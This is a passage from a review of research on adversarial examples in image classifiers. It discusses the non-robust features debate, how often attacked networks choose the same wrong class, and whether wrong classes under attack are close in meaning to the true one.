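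In their reply, the original team stress that networks trained on the shifted-label set learned more from the perturbations than from the visible content. That was true in their own experiment and in Nakkiran's l2 replication, but not under l∞, where his networks predicted the shifted class more often than the true one (40.4% against 23.7%). Even so, 23.7% is well above the 2.5% he got from perturbations without useful features.

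Nakkiran points out that the same logic bears on which wrong class a network chooses. Suppose an attacker perturbs every training image towards the next class in the list but leaves the correct labels in place, so that nobody looking at the training set would notice anything wrong. A network trained on these images should learn to call ordinary cats "bird" and ordinary dogs "deer". He infers from the original CIFAR-10 figure that it would do so about 43.7% of the time.

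### Useful only for classification?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that a pattern can help with classification without capturing anything important about an image. They propose that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn without class labels. They tried three ways of training without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to match altered versions of the same picture, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove added noise.

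The researchers built robustified and non-robust datasets with the matching procedure of Ilyas and colleagues, then trained networks on them using ordinary supervised training and three other methods. They fitted a linear classifier to each network's internal representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy they got from ordinary training images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.645 with supervised training and 0.141 with diffusion. For robust features, it was 0.880 with supervised training and 0.861 with diffusion.

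Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same, but well between architectures trained with the same method. The way the attacks work may explain part of this. An attack on the contrastive loss lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 78.51% to 70.31%. When Li and colleagues reduced that loss to its simplest part, the attack lowered accuracy to 33.20%. They accept that the divide between methods is not absolute.

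This objection doesn't refute the original claim, because Ilyas and colleagues defined usefulness as correlation with the label, and non-robust features meet that definition. Training a network to fill in missing patches does little to make it preserve a faint pattern that contributes almost nothing to the picture, however well that pattern predicts the class. The objection does count against the idea that non-robust features are basic properties of objects that any good vision system would find. It has less force for classifiers' mistakes, because classifiers learn from labels.

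### Sorting adversarial examples into two kinds

Ilyas and Nakkiran may both be right, each about a different kind of adversarial example. Crawford and colleagues estimated how common each kind is among ordinary targeted PGD attacks. They call an adversarial example a "bug" only if it does not work by adding or removing predictive features of the data.

Their method relies on the finding that networks with different random starting weights usually learn similar features. For each network they attack, they train four more in the same way and average the outputs of those four. They then measure how far the perturbation moves this average, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. They divide the result by the typical distance between the outputs for ordinary images of the true class and those for ordinary images of the target class. A score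 of 1 means that the perturbation changes the average output as much as, say, replacing a real deer with a real dog typically would. A score near 0 means that the average output hardly changes, so the attack probably exploited a bug.

The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that keeps the loss low when the network's weights change slightly.

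| l∞ budget | Standard network | Network trained with SAM | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

For standard networks, most successful attacks exploit bugs when the budget is very small, but almost none do by 8/255. Apparently, changing a predictive feature takes a larger budget than exploiting a bug, but attacks change features when the budget allows. Adversarially trained networks follow the same pattern at larger budgets. They resist most attacks at 5/255 and 8/255, so their percentages at those budgets are based on far fewer successful attacks.

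Two further results suggest that the score measures a real difference. First, after random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, ordinary PGD examples made with a budget of 16/255 kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Examples made with Nakkiran's method at the same budget kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the true class. Second, training with SAM sharply reduced the share of bugs without making the features more robust. The average l2 change needed to manipulate predictive features was 0.38 for both standard and SAM-trained networks, and 1.61 for adversarially trained ones.

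The score treats agreement between networks as a sign of real features, so a predictive pattern that only the attacked network had learned would wrongly count as a bug. The score also registers any large change in the other networks' outputs, whichever class they move towards. A high score therefore shows that the perturbation changed evidence about the class, but not that it added evidence for the target. Crawford and colleagues expect bugs and features to lie on a continuous spectrum.

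The relabelling experiments, which the same team repeated, remain better evidence about the target class. New networks trained on a random-label set reached 62.0% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and those trained on a shifted-label set reached 33.4%. With Nakkiran's perturbations, the accuracies were 11.3% and 7.8%.

### How much of the original claim stands?

The result for the robustified set has held up least well in later tests. Li and colleagues tested networks trained on such sets with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks than PGD alone. About 19% of answers stayed correct under attacks with an l2 budget of 0.5, close to the original 21.85%, but only about 12% did with an l∞ budget of 4/255. When networks were trained with contrastive learning, almost none did. Li and colleagues concluded that robust features may not be enough to make a network robust.

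Crawford and colleagues found a similar weakness but explained it differently. At 8/255, their network trained on a robustified set classified 2.0% of images correctly, against 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. Only 9.6% of the successful attacks on it scored below 0.10, so most worked by changing predictive features. The robustified images must therefore still have contained non-robust features, perhaps because the two kinds are entangled. On this account, the matching procedure failed to isolate robust features, so the result doesn't show how robust a network would be if it used only those.

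The evidence supports the central claim that non-robust features carry real information about the class, at least for networks that learn from labels. Ilyas and colleagues, Goh, Nakkiran, and Crawford and colleagues all trained networks on shifted-label sets made with standard PGD, and each time the networks recognised far more ordinary images than the visible content of the training set could explain. The broader claim that every adversarial example relies on such features has not held up.

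How much we can learn from a wrong answer under attack therefore depends on the size and type of the perturbation. If ordinary PGD with a budget of 8/255 makes a standard network classify a wolf as a truck, the perturbation has very probably changed patterns that other networks also use. With a budget of 1/255, the mistake is more likely due to a quirk of that one network. None of these experiments examined mistakes on unaltered images.

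## How do non-robust features decide which wrong class is chosen?

Suppose the robust features in a photograph of a cat give logits of 3.0 for "cat", 2.0 for "dog" and 0 for "truck", and the non-robust features initially contribute nothing. An attacker then adds a perturbation that changes only the non-robust contributions, by −1.0 for "cat", +0.5 for "dog" and +2.8 for "truck". In network A, the logits become 2.0, 2.5 and 2.8, so it predicts "truck". Network B uses the same features but gives half the weight to the non-robust features for "truck", so its "truck" logit is 1.4 and it predicts "dog".

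| | Cat | Dog | Truck | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack, either network | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | cat |
| Network A after the attack | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 | truck |
| Network B after the attack | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | dog |
| Network A, if the cat looks more like a dog | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 | dog |

In the last row, the cat's visible features give "dog" 2.4 instead of 2.0, which changes network A's answer. A weaker truck pattern would also change it. If the pattern added 2.0 instead of 2.8, "dog" would win by 0.5. The wrong class therefore depends on how the network ranked the classes before the attack, which pattern the perturbation adds, and how much weight the network gives that pattern.

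The starting image can greatly affect whether a targeted attack succeeds. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* (2021) describes attacks meant to make a network classify images as "snake" when the attacker can only work with a different network, which has a "lizard" class but no "snake" class. The attacker pushes images towards "lizard", hoping that the attacked network will classify them as "snake". Averaged over six networks, this succeeded for 84% of monkey pictures but only 32% of clothing pictures. Monkeys were not the best starting point for every target class, so success depended on the combination of starting class and target class.

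### Same mistakes and different mistakes

Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, studied how often two networks choose the same wrong class. They took images that both networks classified correctly, perturbed them to attack the first network, and showed the second network the perturbed images that fooled the first. The second network makes the "same mistake" if it gives the same wrong class as the first, makes a "different mistake" if it gives another wrong class, as network B does above, and is "unfooled" if it still gives the true class. The rate of each outcome is its share of all the images that fooled the first network.

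The researchers used three datasets with ten classes each: Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, and STL-10 (larger colour photographs, with only 5,000 for training). They trained four small networks on Fashion-MNIST, and five common architectures from the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet families on the other two. They trained each architecture three times, twice from the same initial weights and once from different ones. They also compared each attacked network with earlier versions of itself, saved during training. The attacks were ten-step PGD and a one-step gradient method, with l2 budgets of 1.0 for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 5.0 for STL-10. Some attacks were untargeted, and others aimed at a random class.

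When an image also fooled the second network, it usually caused the same mistake. Across pairs of networks, how often the second network was fooled and how often it made the same mistake had a correlation above 0.99. Both rates were higher when the networks were more similar. To measure similarity, the researchers moved each image in the direction of the attack and recorded how far it moved before each network changed its answer. The second network made the same mistake less often when the average gap between the two distances was larger, with a correlation below −0.90.

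The 0.99 correlation is less impressive than it looks because the total includes same mistakes. If the rate of different mistakes were 20% for every pair of networks, the correlation would be exactly 1, even if same mistakes were always rarer. The correlation mainly shows that the rate of different mistakes varies little compared with the rate of same mistakes.

Nearly identical networks also made different mistakes. On STL-10, two networks with the same architecture and initial weights made different mistakes on around 20% of the images under the targeted one-step attack. These networks differ only in random details of training, such as the order of the images. Even a network and an earlier version of itself sometimes chose different wrong classes.

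The networks still disagreed under stronger attacks. As Waseda and colleagues raised the attack budget on CIFAR-10, the networks made the same mistake more often, while the rate of different mistakes stayed about constant or rose. Where that rate stayed constant, different mistakes became a smaller share of the images that fooled both networks, because more images fooled both.

### How much agreement would chance produce?

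Two networks can make the same mistake even if the attack adds no pattern for the wrong class. An untargeted attack might only weaken the evidence for "cat". If both networks already ranked "dog" second, both will then answer "dog".

Attacks with random targets avoid most of this problem, because the target is usually not the runner-up. Waseda and colleagues used such an attack against a ResNet-18 on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, then tested the perturbed images on a VGG-16. Of the 676 images that fooled both networks, 426 (63%) caused the same mistake. If the VGG-16's wrong answers had nothing to do with the target, the mistakes would match about one time in nine, or 11%. The perturbations must have carried something specific to the target class that both networks used.

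*Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) proposes misclassification agreement as a score for this kind of comparison. It has the same form as error consistency but uses only the images that both systems get wrong, and it counts the systems as agreeing only if they choose the same wrong class. The expected agreement is calculated from how often each system gives each answer on those images. ResNet-18 and VGG-16 have an observed agreement of 63% and an expected agreement of about 11%, so their score is (0.63 − 0.11)/(1 − 0.11), or roughly 0.58, on a scale where independent choices would give 0 and identical choices would give 1.

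Agreement was much lower with more classes. Waseda and colleagues repeated the comparison on FGVC-Aircraft, which has 100 visually similar types of aircraft. With targeted attacks on a ResNet-18, only 6% to 10% of the images that fooled a VGG-16 caused the same mistake, though this is still several times the chance level of 1%. With untargeted attacks, the same mistakes were common, and different mistakes tended to stay within one manufacturer. The researchers suggest that targeted attacks are harder, so they rely more on patterns that only the attacked network uses. The shared starting ranking could also explain part of the gap, since it makes agreement more likely under untargeted attacks but has little effect when targets are random.

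### One image with patterns of two classes

The relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues can explain why different networks make the same mistake. If a perturbation adds a pattern found in ordinary images of dogs, several networks may classify the perturbed image as "dog". Waseda and colleagues asked whether this could also explain why networks make different mistakes on the same image. They hypothesized that one perturbed image can contain patterns of two wrong classes, such as "dog" and "frog", and that each network's prediction depends on which pattern it weights more heavily.

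To test this, they attacked two networks at once, with a separate random target for each. The attack looks for a perturbed image x′ that minimises

L(F₁, x′, t₁) + L(F₂, x′, t₂)

within the budget. The first term is low when network F₁ answers t₁, and the second is low when network F₂ answers t₂. On CIFAR-10, the attack got both answers at once for 92% or more of the images. On Fashion-MNIST, it did so for 46% to 93%, depending on the pair of networks.

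The researchers then made two training sets from the same perturbed images, one labelling each image with t₁ and the other with t₂. If new networks trained on each set can recognise ordinary images, the perturbations must contain useful patterns for both targets. The table shows accuracy on unaltered test images. Conv-2 and FC-2 are small networks, the first convolutional and the second fully connected. The new VGG-16 networks used batch normalisation, a common aid to training.

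| Dataset | Networks attacked | New network | Labels t₁ | Labels t₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Conv-2 and FC-2 | Conv-2 | 82.9% | 80.3% |
| | | FC-2 | 62.5% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | 51.3% | 10.2% |
| | | VGG-16 | 53.9% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Two ResNet-18s | ResNet-18 | 50.1% | 59.2% |
| | | VGG-16 | 54.1% | 58.9% |
| STL-10 | ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | 24.0% | 53.7% |
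| | | VGG-16 | 25.4% | 56.0% |
| STL-10 | Two VGG-16s | ResNet-18 | 38.4% | 52.2% |
| | | VGG-16 | 51.8% | 52.4% |

Random guessing gives 10% accuracy on all three datasets. Waseda and colleagues write that accuracy was above this level for all pairs of attacked networks, but one CIFAR-10 result, 10.2%, is indistinguishable from guessing. In their supplementary results, a ResNet-18 trained on images that had fooled two VGG-16 networks also barely beat guessing, at 11.0%.

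These two failures seem more likely to come from failed training runs than from missing patterns, though the researchers don't discuss this explanation. A VGG-16 trained on the same images and labels reached 71.0% in the first case and 73.1% in the second. In the second case, the two attacked networks also shared an architecture and initial weights, so either set of labels should be about equally easy to learn. Yet the new ResNet-18 scored 63.5% with one set and 11.0% with the other.

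Random targets also allow the leakage of robust features that Goh measured, which by itself gave 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The lowest STL-10 results in the table, 24.0% and 25.4%, are close to that figure, and the supplementary results for two ResNet-18s include 18.6% and 20.1%. The datasets and budgets differ, so the comparison is loose, but it makes these four results poor evidence for non-robust features. Results of 50% or more are harder to explain by leakage. Fixed shifts, such as the next class in the list for one network and the class after that for the other, would have given a cleaner test.

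### Does this explain ordinary different mistakes?

The experiment shows that one image can contain patterns of two wrong classes, but Waseda and colleagues put both patterns there deliberately. The different mistakes in their first set of experiments came from attacks on a single network and could have arisen in another way.

Suppose a perturbation of the cat image lowers the "cat" logit from 3.0 to 1.5 in both networks. It also exploits a quirk in network A that raises "truck" by 2.8. Network A's logits are now 1.5 for "cat", 2.0 for "dog" and 2.8 for "truck", so it predicts "truck". Network B lacks the quirk, so its "truck" logit stays at 0 and it predicts "dog". The networks make different mistakes even though the perturbation added no pattern of dogs or trucks. Nakkiran's attack exploits quirks of this kind, and Crawford and colleagues found that they account for many successful attacks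 at small budgets. Waseda and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that all mistakes, whether the same or different across networks, come from non-robust features.

They also give a mathematical example of how weights matter, based on the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues. Two classifiers use the same 1,000 weak features, but the first gives the most weight to the features at the end of the list and the second to those at the start. Each is right more than 99% of the time on ordinary data. When an attacker reverses the first 500 features, the first classifier is still right more than 90% of the time, because it relies mostly on the other half, while the second is right less than 10% of the time. The example has only two classes, so it shows how an attack can fool one classifier but not another. The researchers say the argument extends to different wrong answers when there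 are more classes, but they don't work out that case.

### Patterns that several networks share

If different mistakes come from differences in weighting, a perturbation that uses only widely shared patterns should cause fewer different mistakes. Waseda and colleagues tested this by attacking a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121 jointly, using the same 5,000 images and random targets as in the attack on the ResNet-18 alone. They again checked the predictions of a VGG-16.

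| Result among 5,000 images | ResNet-18 attacked alone | Attacked with DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 not fooled | 414 | 1,988 |
| ResNet-18 fooled, VGG-16 not | 3,910 | 1,954 |
| Both fooled, different mistakes | 250 | 216 |
| Both fooled, same mistake | 426 | 842 |

Cases where the models made the same mistake almost doubled, which is good evidence that several architectures respond to some patterns in much the same way. The attack fooled the ResNet-18 less often, presumably because it could no longer exploit patterns that only this network used.

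The evidence that different mistakes became rarer is weaker. Their number fell from 250 to 216, but far fewer images fooled the ResNet-18. Different mistakes rose from 5.5% to 7.2% of the images that fooled the ResNet-18, which is how the researchers define the rate elsewhere, but fell from 37% to 20% of the images that fooled both networks. The last comparison is the most relevant to the choice of wrong class, and it supports the hypothesis. When the joint attack fooled the VGG-16, it was much more likely to produce the intended answer.

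### Do ordinary mistakes work the same way?

A network might misclassify an ordinary, unperturbed photograph because the photograph happens to contain a non-robust pattern of the wrong class. For example, a cat picture might contain a faint texture that is common in pictures of trucks. But networks could also make the same mistakes because of visible similarities between classes.

*Causal Explanations of Image Misclassifications* (2020) compares six architectures on ordinary images and finds much the same confusions in all of them. Each tended to confuse cats with dogs and cars with trucks, in both directions. Frogs were more likely to be misclassified as cats than cats were as frogs. Confusions between ships and planes were less consistent. This suggests that the images strongly influence which wrong class is chosen, but cats and dogs share both visible and imperceptible features, so the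 result doesn't show which kind causes the confusion.

The weights matter on ordinary images too. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, measured how often two networks give the same wrong answer on unperturbed test images. Pairs did so more often when both networks had settled in the same region of weight space, meaning that blending their weights still gives a low loss, than when they had settled in different regions. This may be partly because networks from the same region misclassify more of the same images, which the measure does not separate from choosing the same wrong class.

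### Learning from another network's errors

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, which gave it a test accuracy of 63.1%. He ran it on all 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, labeled with its wrong answers. He didn't perturb the images. A new ResNet-18 trained on only these images classified 49.7% of the ordinary test images correctly.

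The new network never saw a correctly labeled picture, so the first network's errors must have contained information about the true classes. Engstrom and colleagues explain this with an example from Wallace's figure, a horse that the first network called a frog. If the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label green pictures "frog", including that horse. A new network trained on these labels learns the same association, which helps it recognise real frogs because they often appear against green.

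Wallace saw the result as a form of distillation, in which one network learns from another's answers. He argued that the relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues work the same way and that such learning doesn't require perturbations. In a more extreme version, he trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and had it classify pictures of clothing as digits, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on the labelled clothing recognised 91.04% of real digits.

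The original team replied that they also had feature distillation in mind. The labels can pass on useful features only if the first network's answers depend on those features. The team also pointed to Nakkiran's perturbations. These are labeled by a trained network, yet a new network trained on them learns almost nothing about the true classes, so labels from a trained network are not enough by themselves to pass on useful features.

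The result suggests that an ordinary wrong answer often reflects a real resemblance between the image and the wrong class, but it doesn't show whether the resemblance is robust. The resemblance could come from a robust feature such as a green background, which is plainly visible and which a small perturbation could not remove. One could separate robust from non-robust features by repeating the experiment with the errors of an adversarially trained network and measuring how much less a new network learns. Wallace's first network was also far less accurate than a fully trained one, so its errors may not be typical.

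### Rebuilding images from logits

In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) examined misclassified images by training a generator network to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from a classifier's logits. If the classifier had mistaken the whole scene for something else, the reconstruction might show an object of the wrong class.

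The generator reconstructed misclassified photographs about as faithfully as correctly classified ones, for both a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-152. The researchers concluded that the classifier represents the misclassified images well but gets them wrong because its boundaries between classes are in the wrong places.

Adversarial examples gave a different result. The rebuilt pictures still looked much like the originals for the adversarially trained network, but some changed noticeably for the standard network. One attacked fire engine was rebuilt with a different colour and shape and no longer looked like a fire engine. So an attack may distort a standard network's logits more than an ordinary mistake does, although this is based on looking at selected examples.

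A small pattern could have decided the classifier's answer even when the picture rebuilt from its logits is faithful. Logits of 3.0 for "cat" and 2.9 for "dog" give a different prediction from logits of 2.9 and 3.0, but a generator would produce almost the same picture from either. Teterwak and colleagues also fed 500 rebuilt pictures back to the classifiers. When the standard network had misclassified the original photograph, it gave the rebuilt version the same wrong class only 29.9% of the time, compared with 49.3% agreement for photographs it had classified correctly. The rebuilt pictures therefore often lacked whatever had produced the wrong answer. The experiment doesn't show whether that was a non-robust feature or a visible detail, because the logits combine both.

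### Removing fine detail from misclassified images

*Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. It argues that non-robust features sometimes mislead standard networks on ordinary photographs, and it compares a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The standard network misclassified 11,927 images, and the adversarially trained network got 2,140 of those (about 18%) right. The paper calls these 2,140 images the jammed set.

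They then blurred the images by filtering out high frequencies, which carry fine detail. The standard network classified 31.8% of the blurred jammed set correctly, up from 0%. The same blur lowered its accuracy from 100% to 85.1% on images that both networks had got right. Fine detail therefore seems to have contributed to some of the mistakes.

Two things weaken this inference. First, the standard network scored 0% on the jammed set by definition, so changing the images could only raise its accuracy. Many of these images may have been close calls, where almost any alteration would change the network's answer. Cropping the outer 2% of the images removed 738 of the 2,140 from the jammed set, because one or both networks changed their answers, and added 873 others. Comparing two standard networks would help show how much recovery to expect from close calls alone, but Zhang and colleagues do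 not report such a comparison. Second, the filter removes fine detail, which is not the same as non-robust features and can include visible texture as well as faint patterns.

They also tested whether a jammed image's fine detail could cause the same mistake on another image. They combined the jammed image's high frequencies with the low frequencies of an image that both networks had classified correctly. The standard network assigned the jammed image's wrong class to the combined image in only 0.17% of random pairs, close to the 0.1% expected from random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They conclude that fine detail misleads the network only when it lines up with the coarse structure of the original image.

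The image's starting logits are another possible explanation. A faint pattern that adds 0.5 to the "dog" logit changes the answer if the image started at 3.0 for "cat" and 2.8 for "dog", but not if "dog" started at 2.0. Both networks had classified the second image in each pair correctly, so its own class may often have had a large lead. Measuring how far the wrong class's logit rose, instead of counting changed answers, would show whether the fine detail carried evidence for that class.

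## Are the wrong classes chosen under attack close in meaning?

If most attacks only weakened the evidence for the true class, networks would choose the class they ranked next, which would usually be related to the true one. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) measured how often the wrong classes chosen under attack are related to the true one.

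The researchers started with the 19,025 ImageNet validation images that seven networks all classified correctly. Five of the networks were convolutional, including AlexNet and ResNet-50, and two were vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The researchers computed perturbations on one network, using either PGD or an attack by Carlini and Wagner that keeps the l2 size of the change small, and tested the perturbed images on the other six. This gave 289,244 cases in which an image perturbed using one network also fooled another.

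In 71.1% of these cases, the second network's wrong answer was already among its top five classes for the unperturbed image. The true class takes one of those five places, so the answer was one of just four wrong classes out of 999. A random choice would land there about 0.4% of the time. (The paper's text gives a count of 215,717, which would be 74.6% of the total. The 71.1% in its table is more likely to be right, because it agrees with the separate rates for the two attacks, 71.5% and 70.5%. A count of 205,717 would fit, so the text may contain a misprint.)

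The researchers also used ImageNet's WordNet hierarchy to check whether the wrong class belonged to the same group as the true one. The chance level in the table below is the share of mistakes that would fall in the same group if the second network picked a wrong class at random.

| Group of the true class | Classes in group | Wrong class in same group | Chance level | Wrong class in starting top five |
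|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms | 410 | 90.0% | 41% | 72.8% |
| Artefacts | 522 | 89.3% | 52% | 70.2% |
| Dog family | 130 | 84.6% | 13% | 75.7% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 6% | 71.3% |
| Clothing | 49 | 38.8% | 5% | 70.8% |
| Wheeled vehicles | 43 | 58.6% | 4% | 80.0% |
| Cat family | 13 | 51.3% | 1% | 75.9% |
| Electronic equipment | 13 | 12.6% | 1% | 64.9% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1% | 63.8% |

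The cat family is better evidence than the dog family, although the figure for dogs is the most striking at first sight. ImageNet has so many dog breeds that a wrong answer can easily be a dog by chance. Only about half of the wrong answers for cats stayed in the family, but that is more than 40 times the chance level, compared with six to seven times for dogs. A network that answered "dog" whenever it was unsure could also inflate the figure for dogs, but not the one for cats.

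Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that attacked images of organisms are misclassified as another class in the same group considerably more often than those of artefacts. This is true for the smaller groups, but the rates for the two branches as a whole are almost equal, at 90.0% and 89.3%.

### Does meaning decide, or the starting ranking?

In the last row of the table, wrong answers for mechanisms stayed in the same group hardly more often than chance, presumably because WordNet groups mechanisms by what they do and not by how they look. Yet 63.8% of those answers were in the second network's initial top five. Across the table, the share in the top five varies only between about 64% and 80%, while the share in the same group varies between 1.6% and 90%. So the second network's wrong answer is usually a class it already ranked highly, and that class is related in meaning only where the ranking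 follows meaning.

A wrong class outside a network's top five can still be close in meaning to the correct one. One of the vision transformers, ViT-Base, chose a top-five class for only 64.0% of the dog-family images that fooled it, compared with 87.7% for AlexNet. But its wrong answers were in the dog family slightly more often (85.7% against 81.7%). When ViT-Base chose a class outside its top five, that class was often another breed of dog.

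The related answers are more surprising because the attacks aimed at random classes. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) picked a random wrong class for each image and pushed the attacked network towards it, trying up to five classes if the attack failed. A random class is rarely in the second network's top five, so at most roughly 30% of the successful transfers can have reached the target class. In the rest, the perturbation changed the second network's answer without moving it to the target.

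Waseda and colleagues aimed each attack at a randomly chosen class. When an image fooled both networks, the second network usually predicted the target class as well on CIFAR-10, but rarely did so among 100 types of aircraft. When many classes are similar, a small disruption is enough to shift the second network's prediction to a similar class, long before the target's pattern is strong enough to determine the prediction.

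### How far the selection of images matters

Several choices in the ImageNet study favour wrong answers related to the correct one. The researchers checked the other networks after every step of the attack and kept the smallest change that fooled them. Suppose a network gives an image logits of 3.0 for "cat", 2.0 for "dog" and 0 for "truck", and each step lowers "cat" by 0.3 and raises "truck" by 0.4. After four steps, the logits are 1.8, 2.0 and 1.6, and the network answers "dog". After five steps, "truck" ties with "dog" at 2.0, and after six it wins. The study would record only "dog", the answer closer in meaning to "cat", because it kept the first change that fooled the network.

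The study also leaves out every image that failed to transfer. Across the 42 ordered pairs of seven networks, the two attacks made about 1.6 million attempts to fool a second network, and only 18% succeeded. The successes probably include a disproportionate number of images whose two most likely classes had similar probabilities before the attack. In the companion study, Ozbulak and colleagues divided the second-highest probability for each unperturbed image by the highest, and found that images with a higher ratio transferred more often (a correlation of 0.58 for PGD) and needed smaller changes.

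Even without an attack, random noise or a change in contrast within the same l∞ limit changed at least one network's answer for 9,615 of the 19,025 images. That limit was 38/255, almost five times the 8/255 common in other work, so some of the perturbations may also have altered visible features. Noise could serve as a control. If it moves images to related classes as often as attacks do, then the 71.1% reflects how close the classes already were and has little to do with adversarial perturbations in particular.

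Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, avoided the selection problem by running untargeted attacks directly on each network, so the images did not have to transfer. They used 20-step PGD with an l∞ limit of 8/255 and divided CIFAR-10 into two superclasses, animals and vehicles. When a standard network made a mistake under attack, the wrong class was in the correct superclass 80.0% of the time, compared with 84.5% for mistakes on unaltered images and about 47% expected by chance.

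One paper reports that on CIFAR-100, which groups its classes into 20 superclasses, 36.8% of mistakes under attack stayed in the right superclass, compared with 33.7% without an attack. But the paper's accuracy figures conflict with the 36.8%. Under this attack, the standard network put 0.01% of images in the right class and 24.89% in the right superclass, so only about 25% of its mistakes stayed in the right superclass. It is therefore unclear whether the attack made mistakes slightly more likely or noticeably less likely to stay there. Both 25% and 37% are far above the 4% expected by chance.

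### Stopping at the nearest boundary

How an attack searches for a wrong class affects which one it finds. In *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020) compared seven attacks on four ImageNet networks, using 10,000 images that the networks had classified correctly. For one photograph of a mixing bowl, GoogLeNet's predictions under different attacks included "eggnog", which is usually served in a bowl, and "viaduct".

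"Eggnog" came from DeepFool, an attack that estimates where the nearest boundary between two classes lies and pushes the image just across it. In almost every case, DeepFool swapped the network's top two classes, and the true class stayed in the top three for all 10,000 images. PGD pushed the true class much further down the ranking. DeepFool stops once the predicted class changes, but PGD keeps raising the loss, which removes more of the evidence for the true class.

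To measure the effect on meaning, Mopuri and colleagues counted the images for which the network's answers before and after the attack had a Wu-Palmer similarity below 0.7. About 95% of pairs of ImageNet classes are below that threshold, so an answer above it is closely related to the original. DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack generally produced the fewest answers below the threshold, and PGD and the fast gradient sign method produced more. Among attacks that compute a separate perturbation for each image, a targeted attack that always aims at the class the network considers least likely produced the most. We would expect this if the network's initial ranking of classes follows meaning, because the least likely class is at the bottom of that ranking.

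Universal perturbations, which are single patterns that an attacker adds unchanged to every image, led to wrong classes that were even further in meaning from the correct ones. One such pattern moved 50,000 images into only 17% of GoogLeNet's classes. A perturbation like this mostly pushes images towards the same few classes whatever they show, so the class the model ranked second for the original image matters less.

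### Alike in appearance but not in meaning

Even DeepFool sometimes changes the prediction to a class that is distant in meaning. Mopuri and colleagues show two such cases on GoogLeNet. One pair is brain coral and jackfruit, which both have a bumpy, rounded surface but a Wu-Palmer similarity of only 0.46. The other pair's similarity is 0.35. In both cases, the network had ranked the wrong class second before the attack.

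The researchers compared the classes' weights in GoogLeNet's last layer, as Filus and colleagues later did. The two pairs had similarities of 0.17 and 0.23, while about 95% of all class pairs are below 0.1. The classes in each pair are therefore unusually similar in the network, though not in WordNet. The mistakes are severe when measured by meaning, but a person looking at the pictures would find them fairly easy to understand.

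Surroundings can have the same effect. GoogLeNet confused a yurt with an alp, perhaps because pictures of both often show sky and open landscape, and perhaps because a yurt is shaped a little like a mountain. The classes "eggnog" and "mixing bowl" had a weight similarity of 0.25, and almost all the eggnog pictures contained something like a bowl.

Mopuri and colleagues chose these examples to make a point, and they say such cases are not very common. The top-ranked classes were generally similar in appearance and meaning. The mechanisms in the ImageNet study suggest that whole groups of classes are exceptions.

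### Attacks that aim for severe mistakes

When an attack has no target, a quarter or more of a standard network's mistakes stay in the right superclass, but a targeted attack can make the network choose a class outside it. Ma and colleagues tested this on 1,000 CIFAR-100 test images by targeting each of the 95 classes outside an image's superclass in turn until an attack succeeded. An attack succeeded for every image against the standard network, even with a budget of 4/255.

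In *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*, Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021) designed attacks that seek severe mistakes without testing each class separately. They used iNaturalist-H, which contains photographs of 1,010 species arranged in a biological tree. The LCA height of a mistake ranges from 1 for two species of the same genus to 7 for species from different kingdoms.

Their "greater" attack changes the loss that PGD raises. If z_y is the logit of the true class, the new loss is

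−log( e^(z_y) / ( e^(z_y) + Σ e^(z_j) ) )

where the sum covers only the classes j at a height of at least h from the true class. Raising this loss lowers the true class relative to distant classes and ignores nearby ones. With h = 1, the sum covers every wrong class and the attack is ordinary PGD. A "lower" attack does the reverse and includes only classes within height h. A third, "node-based" attack gives each branch of the tree at height h the highest logit of any species in it, and tries to make a wrong branch win.

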